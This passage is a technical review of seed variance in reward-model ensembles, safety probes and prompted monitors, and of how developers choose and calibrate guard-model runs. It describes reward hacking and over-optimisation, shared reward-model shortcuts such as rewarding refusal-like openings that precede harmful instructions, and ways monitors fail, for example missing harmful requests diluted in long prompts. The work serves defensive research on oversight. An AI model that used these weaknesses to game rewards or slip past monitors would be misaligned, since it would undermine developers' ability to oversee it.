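Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five reward models from one base model, each with a different random seed, which set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the training data. Most of their results are for models with 44 million parameters. In place of human judges, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the training pairs and score the final responses. They ran every experiment twice, once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels reversed, because human annotators disagree roughly that often.

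In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules improved final quality over the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to over-optimisation, while the minimum and the penalised mean did not. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty weight of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

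Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They compared single reward models with five-member ensembles whose members differed in either fine-tuning seed or pretraining seed. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected response beat an ordinary response from the starting model. The table gives these win rates for the largest reward models, using the mean rule for the ensembles.

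| Task | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The choice of combining rule mattered less than the choice of seeds. For summaries, the pretraining ensemble won 90.0% of the time with the mean and 88.3% with the minimum. This seems to conflict with Coste and colleagues' result for the mean, but they selected from 12,500 responses rather than 64. An error that occurs once in 1,000 responses will seldom appear among 64 but almost certainly will among 12,500. Cautious rules should therefore be more valuable when selecting from more responses.

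The results from reinforcement learning show over-optimisation directly. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for assistant replies after the language model was trained on the smallest reward models. Lower rows have a weaker KL penalty, so training could change the language model more to increase the reward.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
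|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the ensembles made almost no difference. As the penalty weakened, the single model's results collapsed first. The pretraining ensemble's results held up best but eventually declined too. The collapse was less severe with larger reward models. At 3 billion weights, only the single model's results had begun to fall at the weakest penalty, 0.01.

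These scores may still be too favourable, because the judge was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison using PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on them. Ensembles still beat single models, but the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more over-optimisation after reinforcement learning. A developer who checks a trained language model with a second reward model should therefore choose one with different pretraining and different preference data.

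### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found that pretraining ensembles did not prevent language models from picking up several habits in training. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human preference data, but about half of the language model's replies after training on the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the source. When the reward was for being faithful to the source, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors less likely but also makes the summaries less useful.

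Each of these habits appeared with the individual members as well as with the ensemble. All the members had learned from the same data that a certain feature goes with better responses, and they kept rewarding it far beyond the range in that data. Disagreement between members is a useful warning for responses near the training data, but it can vanish for responses far from the data if every member extrapolates the same way.

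A standard formula shows the limit. If each of k members has an error variance of s² and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their mean is

s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce the variance by 40%, twenty reduce it by 47.5%, and no number can reduce it by more than half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for a language model trained on the mean reward of k members. If the members' errors average out to zero, the gap between the true reward and the best achievable value shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. If the members share a bias, a larger ensemble only brings the language model closer to what the biased average rewards.

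Gleave and Irving (2022) trained an ensemble of reward models and used the disagreement among them to decide which responses people should label next. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports that this worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and the later results with pretraining seeds support that suspicion.

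Ensemble members from different companies can still fail together. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, with a reward that averaged the answers of four language models from different developers to a yes-or-no question. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment didn't test trained reward models, and one of the four evaluators was the model in training, but the result suggests that using a variety of base models delays reward hacking without preventing it.

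The equivalent risk in safety training would be a reward model that gives high scores to anything phrased like a refusal. If every member of an ensemble learns this shortcut from the preference data, the ensemble will reward responses that open like a refusal and then give harmful instructions. Because the members would agree on these scores, people would have to read the language model's responses to find the problem.

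### Cheaper ensembles and weight averaging

An ensemble of five separate models needs five times as much computing per score as a single model. Heads on a shared base avoid most of this extra computing. Banerjee and colleagues trained their ten heads in 7 hours, after spending 51 hours on the first complete model, and the ten together took up about 9 gigabytes of storage instead of about 90. However, the members are less diverse because they share even more than those of an ordinary fine-tuning ensemble.

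Weight averaging merges several fine-tuned copies of a model into one by averaging each weight across them, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single copy. For heads on a frozen base, this gives exactly the same score as averaging the heads' scores, because each head is a weighted sum. For complete networks, the merged model's score can differ from the average of the copies' scores, and the developer has to test the merged model as a new checkpoint.

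Ramé and colleagues proposed weight-averaged reward models in 2024. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this work covers only copies with different fine-tuning seeds. Copies fine-tuned from one base start close together, so corresponding weights usually still have similar roles, which is not true of separately pretrained models. Weight averaging is therefore hard to combine with separate pretraining, the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Averaging also yields only one score, so a developer who wants to use the minimum score, or to measure disagreement as a warning, has to keep the separate copies.

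### Using disagreement during training

In their 2025 paper, Banerjee and colleagues used the variance between reward models to adjust the KL penalty. They trained the small language model GPT-2 on the mean of their ten heads, with a stronger penalty for responses on which the heads disagreed. They trained 80 copies this way and 80 with an ordinary penalty. By a larger reward model's scores, 5% of the copies with the adjusted penalty and 29% of the others ended up worse than the starting model. All 160 copies used the same ten heads, so the result covers repeated training of the language model but doesn't show what would happen with new reward models.

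Their other paper comes closer to that question. Banerjee and colleagues trained a separate language model on each of 20 heads and kept the seed for reinforcement learning fixed, so only the reward changed. They compared the raw reward, the reward minus 0.1 times the variance, and a new score:

score = (reward − baseline) / variance

The baseline is an average reward that gives more weight to responses with low variance across the other 19 heads. The table shows how often the trained model was no better than its starting version, according to a separate reward model based on human preferences. The results use the loosest limit on KL divergence.

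| Language model | Raw reward | Reward minus 0.1 × variance | Reward divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-1.4B** | 38% | 37% | 25% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 64% | 62% | 5% |

Subtracting the variance barely helped. Coste and colleagues subtracted it from the mean of five models, whereas here the reward came from a single head, so the two results don't conflict. The heads were weak, with an average accuracy of 58.6% on held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so dividing by the variance may help less when the reward model is better. The method also uses the variance of raw scores, and in the first set of ten heads most of that variance was a shift with no bearing on preferences. Removing the shift before calculating the variance might improve the method, but the paper does not test this.

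Banerjee and colleagues also tested how many reward models are needed to estimate the variance, using a simulated choice among options whose true rewards and variances were known. Ignoring the variance gave a worse result than the starting point 3.4% of the time. Using the exact variance reduced this to 0.8%. Estimating the variance from 20 reward models gave 1.0%, from five gave 2.3%, and from three gave 5.2%, which is worse than ignoring the variance. Three reward models are therefore probably too few for any method that divides by their disagreement.

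## How much monitors and probes vary

A probe's results can change when a developer retrains it or updates the language model whose activations it reads. Other monitors are language models given a written instruction to look for harm. They need no training of their own, so their variation comes from the wording of the instruction and from randomness in how they generate their answers.

### How a probe reads activations

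At each layer, a language model represents every token of its input as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to score the token. The simplest design then averages over the whole text:

score = b + average over tokens of (w · x)

Here x is a token's activations, w is the probe's weights and b is a constant.

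Developers often fit these weights by logistic regression. With a small penalty on large weights, the training error has a single lowest point, and training that continues until the weights stop changing ends there regardless of the starting weights or data order. Only different training examples or different activations can then change the probe.

*MIRAGE* (2026) fits this expectation. It uses logistic regression to detect when a language model is encoding text, and repeats the training with three seeds. It measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a positive case scores above a negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. For two of the three language models, AUROC varied by at most 0.002 between seeds. For the third, it ranged from 0.968 to 0.981. The weight vectors from different seeds were within about 4 degrees of each other. Fully converged training on identical data would have given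 no variation, so the seeds probably changed the data or training stopped slightly early.

Probes with hidden layers or attention are small neural networks, so different training runs can reach different solutions with low error. An attention probe also learns how much weight to give each token, and one run might rely on the names of hacking tools while another relies on verbs such as "exploit". If both clues work equally well on the training data, the two probes will give different results only on text that contains one clue without the other.

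### One hundred seeds per design

Google DeepMind measured this variation in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. It trained ten probe designs, with 100 seeds each, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every training step used all 3,175 examples, so the seed changed only the starting weights, not the order of the data.

The researchers kept the seed with the lowest validation loss, then measured its loss on deliberately different test data. The validation data covered only two of the nine kinds of test data, short attacks and ordinary short prompts. The test data also included jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations, and long prompts full of code, where harmless examples averaged over 900,000 tokens.

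The loss combines the two error rates. The published results match this formula, in which each rate is an average over its datasets:

loss = (50 × false alarm rate on ordinary prompts + 2 × false alarm rate on harmless security prompts + 5 × miss rate) / 57

A reduction of 0.01 is therefore worth 1.1 percentage points of false alarms on ordinary prompts, or 11 points of misses.

The table shows the test loss for seven of the designs. The rolling attention probe scores windows of ten tokens and takes the highest score. MultiMax takes the highest token value in each of several parts of the probe. AlphaEvolve is an automated system that wrote and tested about 2,500 designs.

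| Design | Median seed on validation | Best seed on validation | Best possible seed on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rolling attention** | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| **Rolling attention, tested with MultiMax** | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| **AlphaEvolve's final design** | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| **Plain attention** | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| **MultiMax** | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| **Linear, average of tokens** | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
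| **Linear, highest moving average** | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

Across the ten designs, choosing the best seed on validation data lowered the test loss by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003. Two designs that use MultiMax account for about 70% of the total gain. Choosing a seed helped the others little and made one linear design slightly worse.

Changing the design reduced loss much more than choosing a seed did. The paper reports a drop from 0.064 to 0.025, but the 0.025 seems to come from a selected seed. The lowest loss for a median seed is 0.027, so the like-for-like gain is 0.037, about 12 times the median gain from choosing a seed.

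Some of that gain may come from the training settings, which suited larger probes. On a separate collection of public datasets, the study's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression. But better training would probably not fix the linear probe's worst failure, which was missing 99% of attacks in long prompts. The probe averages over hundreds of thousands of tokens, which dilutes a short harmful request.

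The two linear designs have the same kind of weights but combine the token scores differently. The best possible seed beat the median seed by only 0.003 when the scores were averaged, but by 0.037 when the design used their highest moving average. The effects of small differences in the weights mostly cancel in an average over a long text, but a single misleading passage can determine the maximum. A linear probe can therefore vary a lot between seeds if its training has not converged and its final score depends on a few tokens.

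The best seed was often much better than the selected one. On average, the best seed beat the median seed by 0.021, while the selected seed beat it by only about a third as much. Part of the difference is luck, because the last column chooses the best seed by its test score. For the rolling attention probe, the published error rates and test sizes imply test noise with a standard deviation of at most about 0.002. The luckiest of 100 equally good seeds would typically beat the average by 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.005, which is the whole gap for that design. Luck can't explain the 0.020 gap for plain attention, so some of those seeds really were better on the test data, but there was no way to tell which ones from validation data without long prompts.

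### Comparing designs when each has 100 seeds

The researchers wanted to know which design would do better if someone again trained 100 probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They estimated this with a bootstrap, which reuses existing results instead of training more probes. It draws 100 seeds at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and records the test loss of the seed with the lowest validation loss. Repeating the draw many times for two designs shows how often each has the lower test loss.

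The rolling attention probe beat both linear designs every time and plain attention more than 99.6% of the time. But it beat AlphaEvolve's design in only 51% of comparisons and its MultiMax version in 48%. Repeating the procedure would therefore be about as likely to reverse its ranking against either of these two designs as to confirm it.

These frequencies depend on fewer seeds than the number 100 suggests. The seed with the lowest validation loss appears in 63% of the random draws and wins whenever it appears. One of the top three seeds wins in 95% of the draws. Each comparison therefore depends mainly on the results of about three seeds per design, all measured on one set of test prompts. Because the same seeds win repeatedly, the researchers used a smoothed bootstrap for their error bars.

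Designs with nearly equal losses can make different mistakes. The selected AlphaEvolve probe wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary short prompts and missed 11.3% of known jailbreaks. The selected rolling attention probe wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed 2.4%. The study gives separate error rates only for the selected seeds, so a developer can't tell how much these rates would change with another 100 seeds.

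Seed variation also distorted AlphaEvolve's search. The researchers think much of the early improvement came from lucky seeds, because the system kept any design that scored well. Later test results improved less than the search scores had. The researchers reduced the problem by training each candidate with several seeds before scoring it.

### Other repeated-seed results

Few studies published in 2025 and 2026 on deception or misuse probes appear to report results for multiple random seeds, so it is hard to tell whether the Gemini results are typical. This is especially true for deception, where the training examples are usually artificial.

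*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes, varying the set-up rather than repeating the same one. The system prompt, the standing instructions given to the language model, explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the choice of layer explained 2.7% and the training dataset 2.5%. Another 23.6% was unexplained, and the design can't separate any effect of the seed from interactions between the other choices. A developer who repeats a deception probe's training with only one system prompt may therefore miss the largest source of variation.

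Cunningham and colleagues retrained the last layers of a language model as a misuse monitor, training each version with three different data orders. Performance showed no clear trend as they increased the number of retrained layers from 1 to 16, and any improvement was within the variation between runs. With only one run of each version, they could easily have chosen to retrain extra layers that brought no benefit.

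Retraining can also change the explanation of why a monitor raises alarms. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) retrained a detector with three new seeds and repeated its analysis of the internal features behind the detector's decisions. Only one of the three retrained detectors replicated the original finding by the criteria set in advance. This doesn't show that the detection rate changed.

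### Updating the model under a fixed probe

When a developer updates a language model but keeps the same probe, the probe's weights are applied to different activations. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a logistic-regression classifier for toxic comments, scaling the activations at each comment's last token to a length of 1 and then adding random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each dimension cut AUROC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so confidence scores were little help in detecting the failure.

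The paper describes this perturbation as a rotation of about 1 degree, but its formula implies a rotation of about 31 degrees. The activations contain 896 numbers, so the noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which is 60% of the length of the original activations.

Other parts of the result are hard to reconcile with the method. In one version, Sahoo and colleagues added the same small vector to every comment's activations. This should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost unchanged, yet AUROC fell to about 50%. The paper's signal-to-noise calculation also implies that the random noise would reverse only about 5% of typical decisions. The experiment also used one seed and no real model updates, which Sahoo and colleagues warn may behave differently, so it is weak evidence about how often a deployed probe would fail.

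*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested real updates to two language models. Some updates were quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. Others were fine-tuning with LoRA or QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model. Duan used linear probes for four tasks at six layers, and trained five copies of each probe on random 85% samples of the training data.

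| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes losing at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantization, three kinds** | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% |
| **LoRA** | −0.037 | 43% |
| **QLoRA** | −0.057 | 54% |

Fine-tuning often made probes worse but seldom useless. AUROC fell below 0.70 for about 14% of probes after fine-tuning and for none after quantization. Across all updates, 57% of probes for private information lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 36% of probes for harmful prompts and 8% of probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. These percentages come from 2,520 results, but they are less precise than they would be if the results were independent, because many share a language model, an update or test prompts.

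Duan retrained the probes on the updated models, which recovered most of the lost performance. The information was still present in the activations, but the original probes no longer extracted it well. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as reinforcement learning changed the language model. Refitting the probe at each stage limited the fall to 0.792, recovering about half of the loss.

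A stable training recipe doesn't protect against this problem. Logistic regression might give nearly identical probes with every seed, and all of them could still fail after the model is updated. Retraining probes on the old activations can't reveal this risk, so the developer has to test the existing probe on the updated model.

### When the ranking survives but the alarms change

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss score shifts that change a deployed probe's false alarm rate. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it when they replaced the language model with a later public version. They made 18 comparisons using 16 updates. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose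 from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any comparison.

This result can occur when all scores shift by the same amount. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts is 2.33 standard deviations above their average score. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would make the same threshold flag about 15%. Harmful prompts would still score above harmless ones as often as before, so AUROC would not change. Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of harmless scores accounted for most of the changes they measured.

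The same problem can affect probes that seem to transfer well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied harmfulness probes from four base models to later models trained from them. The probes remained usable as judged by AUROC, but Shire and Kim report that, at their default threshold, the probes flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful on the distilled models.

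A small drop in scores can also cause many misses. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with one that flagged 1%. With a fixed threshold in this range, a modest fall in scores could cause the probe to lose most of its detections.

### Changes in the serving software

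Even without an update, a model's activations can change with the number of requests processed together or the precision of the arithmetic. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested how this affects probes for film-review sentiment and spam. Across all the set-ups, only 0.08% of verdicts changed when the probes were applied to prompts. Changing the batch size in a common low-precision format moved the activations by about 1% and changed 0.14% of these verdicts. Ordinary rounding therefore has a much smaller effect than the artificial noise used by Sahoo and colleagues.

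The effect was larger when the probe read the model's own reply. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts changed, although accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points. Most of these changes occurred because the model had written different words. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the recorded words differed, but in only about 0.15% of cases where they matched. Khatri trained each probe only once, so the experiment doesn't show how these rates compare with the effect of a new training seed. The rates might be higher for safety probes, whose thresholds often allow very few false alarms.

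### Prompted language models as monitors

A prompted monitor is a language model given an instruction, such as to say whether a message seeks help with a cyberattack. Like a model's refusals, its answers may differ between runs on the same message.

Google DeepMind ran each prompted monitor once at temperature 0 and assumed no sampling variation. But hardware arithmetic can change the output even at that setting. Khatri found that changing the batch size at low precision changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs. Monitors that give their verdict in the first word could be affected too, but the rate may differ because Khatri's models were continuing ordinary text, where several next words may be almost equally likely. A choice between "harmful" and "harmless" may be steadier. Still, the judge in the refusal experiments described earlier sometimes labeled identical replies differently.

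The Gemini researchers compared their original instruction with eight others, some more detailed and some much simpler. Wordings that missed fewer attacks tended to raise more false alarms, and none beat the original on both error rates, so rewording worked rather like moving a threshold. A developer who edits the instruction should measure both rates again, even if the language model is the same. If several people will write their own versions, the test should include several wordings.

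The published error bars don't show whether the prompted monitors or the probes were better, because they measure different kinds of variation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the probes' error bars show how the result would vary if someone trained another 100 seeds and chose again, while the prompted monitors' error bars show how it would vary with different test prompts. A fair comparison would include variation from the choice of test prompts for both, from retraining for the probes, and from repeated attempts for the prompted monitors.

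Developers can avoid the random draw by reading the probability that the language model assigns to a harmful verdict, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their prompted monitor. The probability is a continuous score, so developers can adjust the threshold without rewriting the instruction and see which verdicts were close.

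## Choosing one run and setting its threshold

A developer who trains several copies of a guard model but deploys only one has to choose a run and then set the threshold at which it flags a prompt. If the developer makes both choices on the same test data used to report error rates, the reported rates will usually be lower than the ones users get.

### Why the best run looks better than it is

The run with the lowest measured miss rate probably ranks first partly by luck. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives the best-performing machine-learning model as an example of the winner's curse, in which the winner's measured performance is biased upwards.

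The bias is largest when the candidates are equally good, because then only luck separates them. *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean* (Bowden, Brannath and Glimm, 2014) simulated medical trials that compare six treatments, keep the one with the best result and test it again on new patients. When the treatments were equally good and the two stages equally precise, the average of both stages overstated the chosen treatment's effect by 0.89 standard errors. The second stage was unbiased, but the lucky first result made up half of the average. A developer who retests the chosen run on new prompts should therefore report the new result alone.

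Simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026) confirm that more test data and a wider gap between the candidates both reduce the bias. The bias also grows with the number of candidates. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies that privately test several versions of a model and publish only the best score, which raises the expected score even if every version is equally good.

Choosing the best of several candidates inflates the winner's score less when the candidates are similar. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that the best of 27 related versions needs the same margin over a rival as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely the versions' scores are correlated. Scores from runs of one recipe are also correlated when the runs are tested on the same prompts. In the earlier example with 1,000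 shared prompts, test noise between equally good runs had a standard deviation of 0.31 points, so the best of five such runs would typically look 0.36 points better than it is. If each run had its own 1,000 prompts, the best would typically look about 0.73 points better than it is.

### Correcting each run's result

Shrinkage corrects for luck by moving each run's result towards the average of all the runs:

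corrected result = average + [τ² / (τ² + v)] × (measured result − average)

Here τ² is the between-run variance and v is the variance of the run's test noise. If the runs differ a lot and the test is precise, the multiplier is close to 1 and the correction barely changes the run's result. If test noise explains all the differences, the multiplier is 0 and every run's corrected result is the average. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* gives this formula as the linear correction with the smallest expected squared error when τ² is known and every study has the same sampling error.

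For the best of the five runs in the section on meta-analysis, τ² is 0.124 and v is 0.051 on the log-odds scale, so the multiplier is 0.71. The run's log-odds were 0.485 below the average. The correction reduces this gap to 0.344, which raises the run's estimated miss rate from 2.0% to 2.3%.

Suppose the developer had tested five runs on only 200 separate prompts each and counted 4, 5, 6, 8 and 11 misses. The measured rates would be nearly the same as before, but the corrected rates would be very different.

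| Misses in 1,000 | Measured | Corrected | Misses in 200 | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 4 | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 26 | 2.6% | 2.7% | 5 | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| 31 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 6 | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 38 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 8 | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 55 | 5.5% | 5.1% | 11 | 5.5% | 3.4% |

With 200 prompts per run, the log-odds have a variance of 0.169 and the average test noise is 0.172. The difference is negative, so the estimate of τ² is zero, and the best estimate for every run is the pooled rate of 34 misses in 1,000 prompts, or 3.4%. The DerSimonian–Laird formula, which *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis* describes as possibly the most used, gives a τ² of 0.018. With that value, the corrected rates still range only from 3.4% to 3.8%.

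Five runs that all had a true miss rate of 3.4% would typically produce a best result of about 4 misses and a worst of about 10, much like the results here. Deploying the run with 4 misses does no harm, but it brings no measurable gain, and the developer should not advertise that run's 2.0% miss rate. The runs' true miss rates may still differ, since an estimate of zero variation from only five runs is very imprecise. Finding out would require a longer test.

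The correction for the first set of runs is also uncertain. *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis* points out that conventional methods ignore the uncertainty in τ². The 95% interval for τ² in that example was about 0.02 to 1.27, so the best run's corrected miss rate could be anywhere from 2.8% down to 2.0%.

Shrinkage assumes that the developer had no reason, before testing, to expect one run to be better than another. This holds for runs that differ only in their seeds, but not for runs from different recipes. The correction can also go wrong when one run is very unlike the rest, such as a run whose training failed. Zhao, Lee and Barnes (2010), in *On Application of the Empirical Bayes Shrinkage in Epidemiological Settings*, warn that shrinkage can mislead when groups differ significantly. *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection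 and time‐to‐event endpoint* reports simulations in which shrinkage worked very well for equally good treatments but was more biased than no correction when the treatments differed greatly. Bowden and colleagues describe a safeguard that keeps the corrected estimate within one standard error of the run's own result. The best run above moved by 0.6 standard errors, so the limit would not have affected it.

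### Similar accuracy, different robustness

A chosen run can disappoint because luck raised its test score or because the developer chose it by the wrong measure. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* provides an extreme example of the second problem. An image classifier is certifiably robust on an image if a program can prove that changing the pixels by less than a set amount would never change the classifier's label. The study trained ten small networks with different seeds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ten more to detect frost in photographs of Mars. It tried to certify each network on 100 test images.

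The MNIST networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because the researchers stopped training each network when it reached 99.4%. The share of images with a certificate varied much more. At one size of pixel change, it averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Test noise on 100 images could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so nearly all of this variation comes from differences between the networks.

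The differences also look large because of the chosen size of pixel change. When the permitted change grew by a third, from 0.006 to 0.008, the average share of certified images fell from 82% to 22%. Because the share falls so steeply, a spread of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of only about 14% in the size of change the networks can withstand. Some of the variation may also come from the proving program, which had five minutes per image and could fail to certify an image on which the network was robust.

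For MNIST, the networks' results on two halves of the test images had a correlation of at least 0.966, so the best network on one half would have been a good choice for the other. For the Mars images, the correlation ranged from 0.311 to 0.834, and at four of the six sizes of change it was too low to rule out chance with only ten networks. For most sizes of change, the spread between the Mars networks was also close to what chance could produce with 100 images, so the low correlations may be partly due to having too few test images.

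The paper argues that choosing a seed by its certified robustness is unsound because it treats the seed as a setting to tune. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that the seed is a setting like any other and can safely be chosen on validation data. For deployment, Bethard's view is more convincing, provided the developer measures the chosen run again on separate data. Whether choosing a seed is worth the effort depends on the measure. It gained nothing for fully trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and little for most of the Gemini probes, but it would have gained a lot for robustness on MNIST.

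A study of small image networks can show that runs with equal accuracy may differ greatly on a property nobody selected for, but not how large the difference would be for a text classifier. Attackers on a guard model rewrite sentences instead of adjusting pixels, and most guard models start every run from the same pretrained weights, while the image networks started from random ones. Alderete and colleagues provide closer evidence because they studied guard models. Runs with nearly the same score on familiar prompts differed widely in how many harmless but harmful-looking prompts they flagged.

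### What to choose by

The measure used to choose a run should match how the developer will use the classifier. For most guard models, that means the miss rate at the highest false alarm rate the developer can accept. A classifier can score well on overall measures of ranking and still perform poorly at that false alarm rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. Several separated attacks from harmless prompts reasonably well overall but did badly when allowed very few false alarms.

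Some classifiers barely allow a choice of threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before its verdict were at zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Comparing runs of such a guard by accuracy alone would not reveal this problem.

The choice should also depend on the worst result in any category that matters, not only the average. In this hypothetical example, each category has 1,000 harmful prompts, and both runs have the same false alarm rate:

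| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Fraud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 misses** | 2% | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| **Run 2 misses** | 5% | 4% | 6% | 5% |

Run 1 has the better average, but it misses more than twice as many requests about biological weapons as run 2. The 5-point gap is over four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who considers biological weapons the most serious category should deploy run 2.

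The worst of many small categories will usually look worse than it really is, which is the winner's curse in reverse. Suppose a guard's true miss rate is 5% in each of 20 categories, and each category is tested with 50 prompts. The worst category will typically show a miss rate of about 11%. The developer should therefore name a few critical categories before testing and collect many prompts for each.

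False alarms need the same attention, because a classifier with a low overall false-alarm rate can still have a high rate on one kind of harmless prompt. Shire and Kim set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. At one layer of the language model, the probe flagged 5.3% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in XSTest. After an update to the language model, the probe flagged 48.0% of them at the same threshold.

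### Three sets of data

To keep luck in one step from affecting the next, the developer needs three separate sets of prompts:

1. On the selection set, give each run a provisional threshold that meets the false alarm limit. Compare the runs' miss rates in the critical categories and choose one.
2. Discard the provisional threshold. Set the final one on the calibration set, which needs only harmless prompts if the limit is a false alarm rate.
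3. Measure the miss rate and the false alarm rate on the reporting set, with the run and threshold fixed.

The second set is necessary because the selected run may have won through a lucky threshold. If the harmless prompts in the selection set happened to get unusually low scores from one run, that run could use a lower threshold and catch more harmful prompts, but on new traffic it would exceed the false-alarm limit. Two recent detectors of adversarial inputs follow the same order. *VoteAlign* (2026) completes model selection before the final calibration, and *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) fixes everything that affects the scores before it uses the calibration data.

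Setting a threshold on the test data may make little difference when the data is plentiful and the threshold is not strict. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) studied models that decide when an assistant should interrupt a conversation with a hint. Setting thresholds on 26,410 validation cases instead of the test cases lowered F1 by an average of 0.0016 and at most 0.0041 across 21 systems. A strict safety threshold is more fragile because it may depend on a handful of harmless prompts.

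Near-copies of a prompt should all go into the same set, as in Shire and Kim's later experiments. Otherwise, the reporting set will partly repeat the selection set. If the chosen run fails on the reporting set and the developer picks another, the reporting set has become part of the selection, so the next run must be tested on new prompts.

### A new threshold for every run

Two runs can rank prompts equally well and still score them on different scales. Suppose run A's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 for harmless prompts and another with an average of 4 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. Run B scores every prompt 0.5 lower than run A does, so it ranks them in the same order.

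| | Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run A** | 2.33 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| **Run B with A's threshold** | 2.33 | 0.2% | 12.0% |
| **Run B with its own threshold** | 1.83 | 1.0% | 4.7% |

With the copied threshold, run B looks much worse at catching harmful prompts, although it is just as good. If its scores had been 0.5 higher instead, the copied threshold would have given a false alarm rate of 3.4% and a miss rate of 1.5%, and run B would have looked better at catching harmful prompts. A developer who compares runs at one shared threshold may therefore choose the run that flags most readily.

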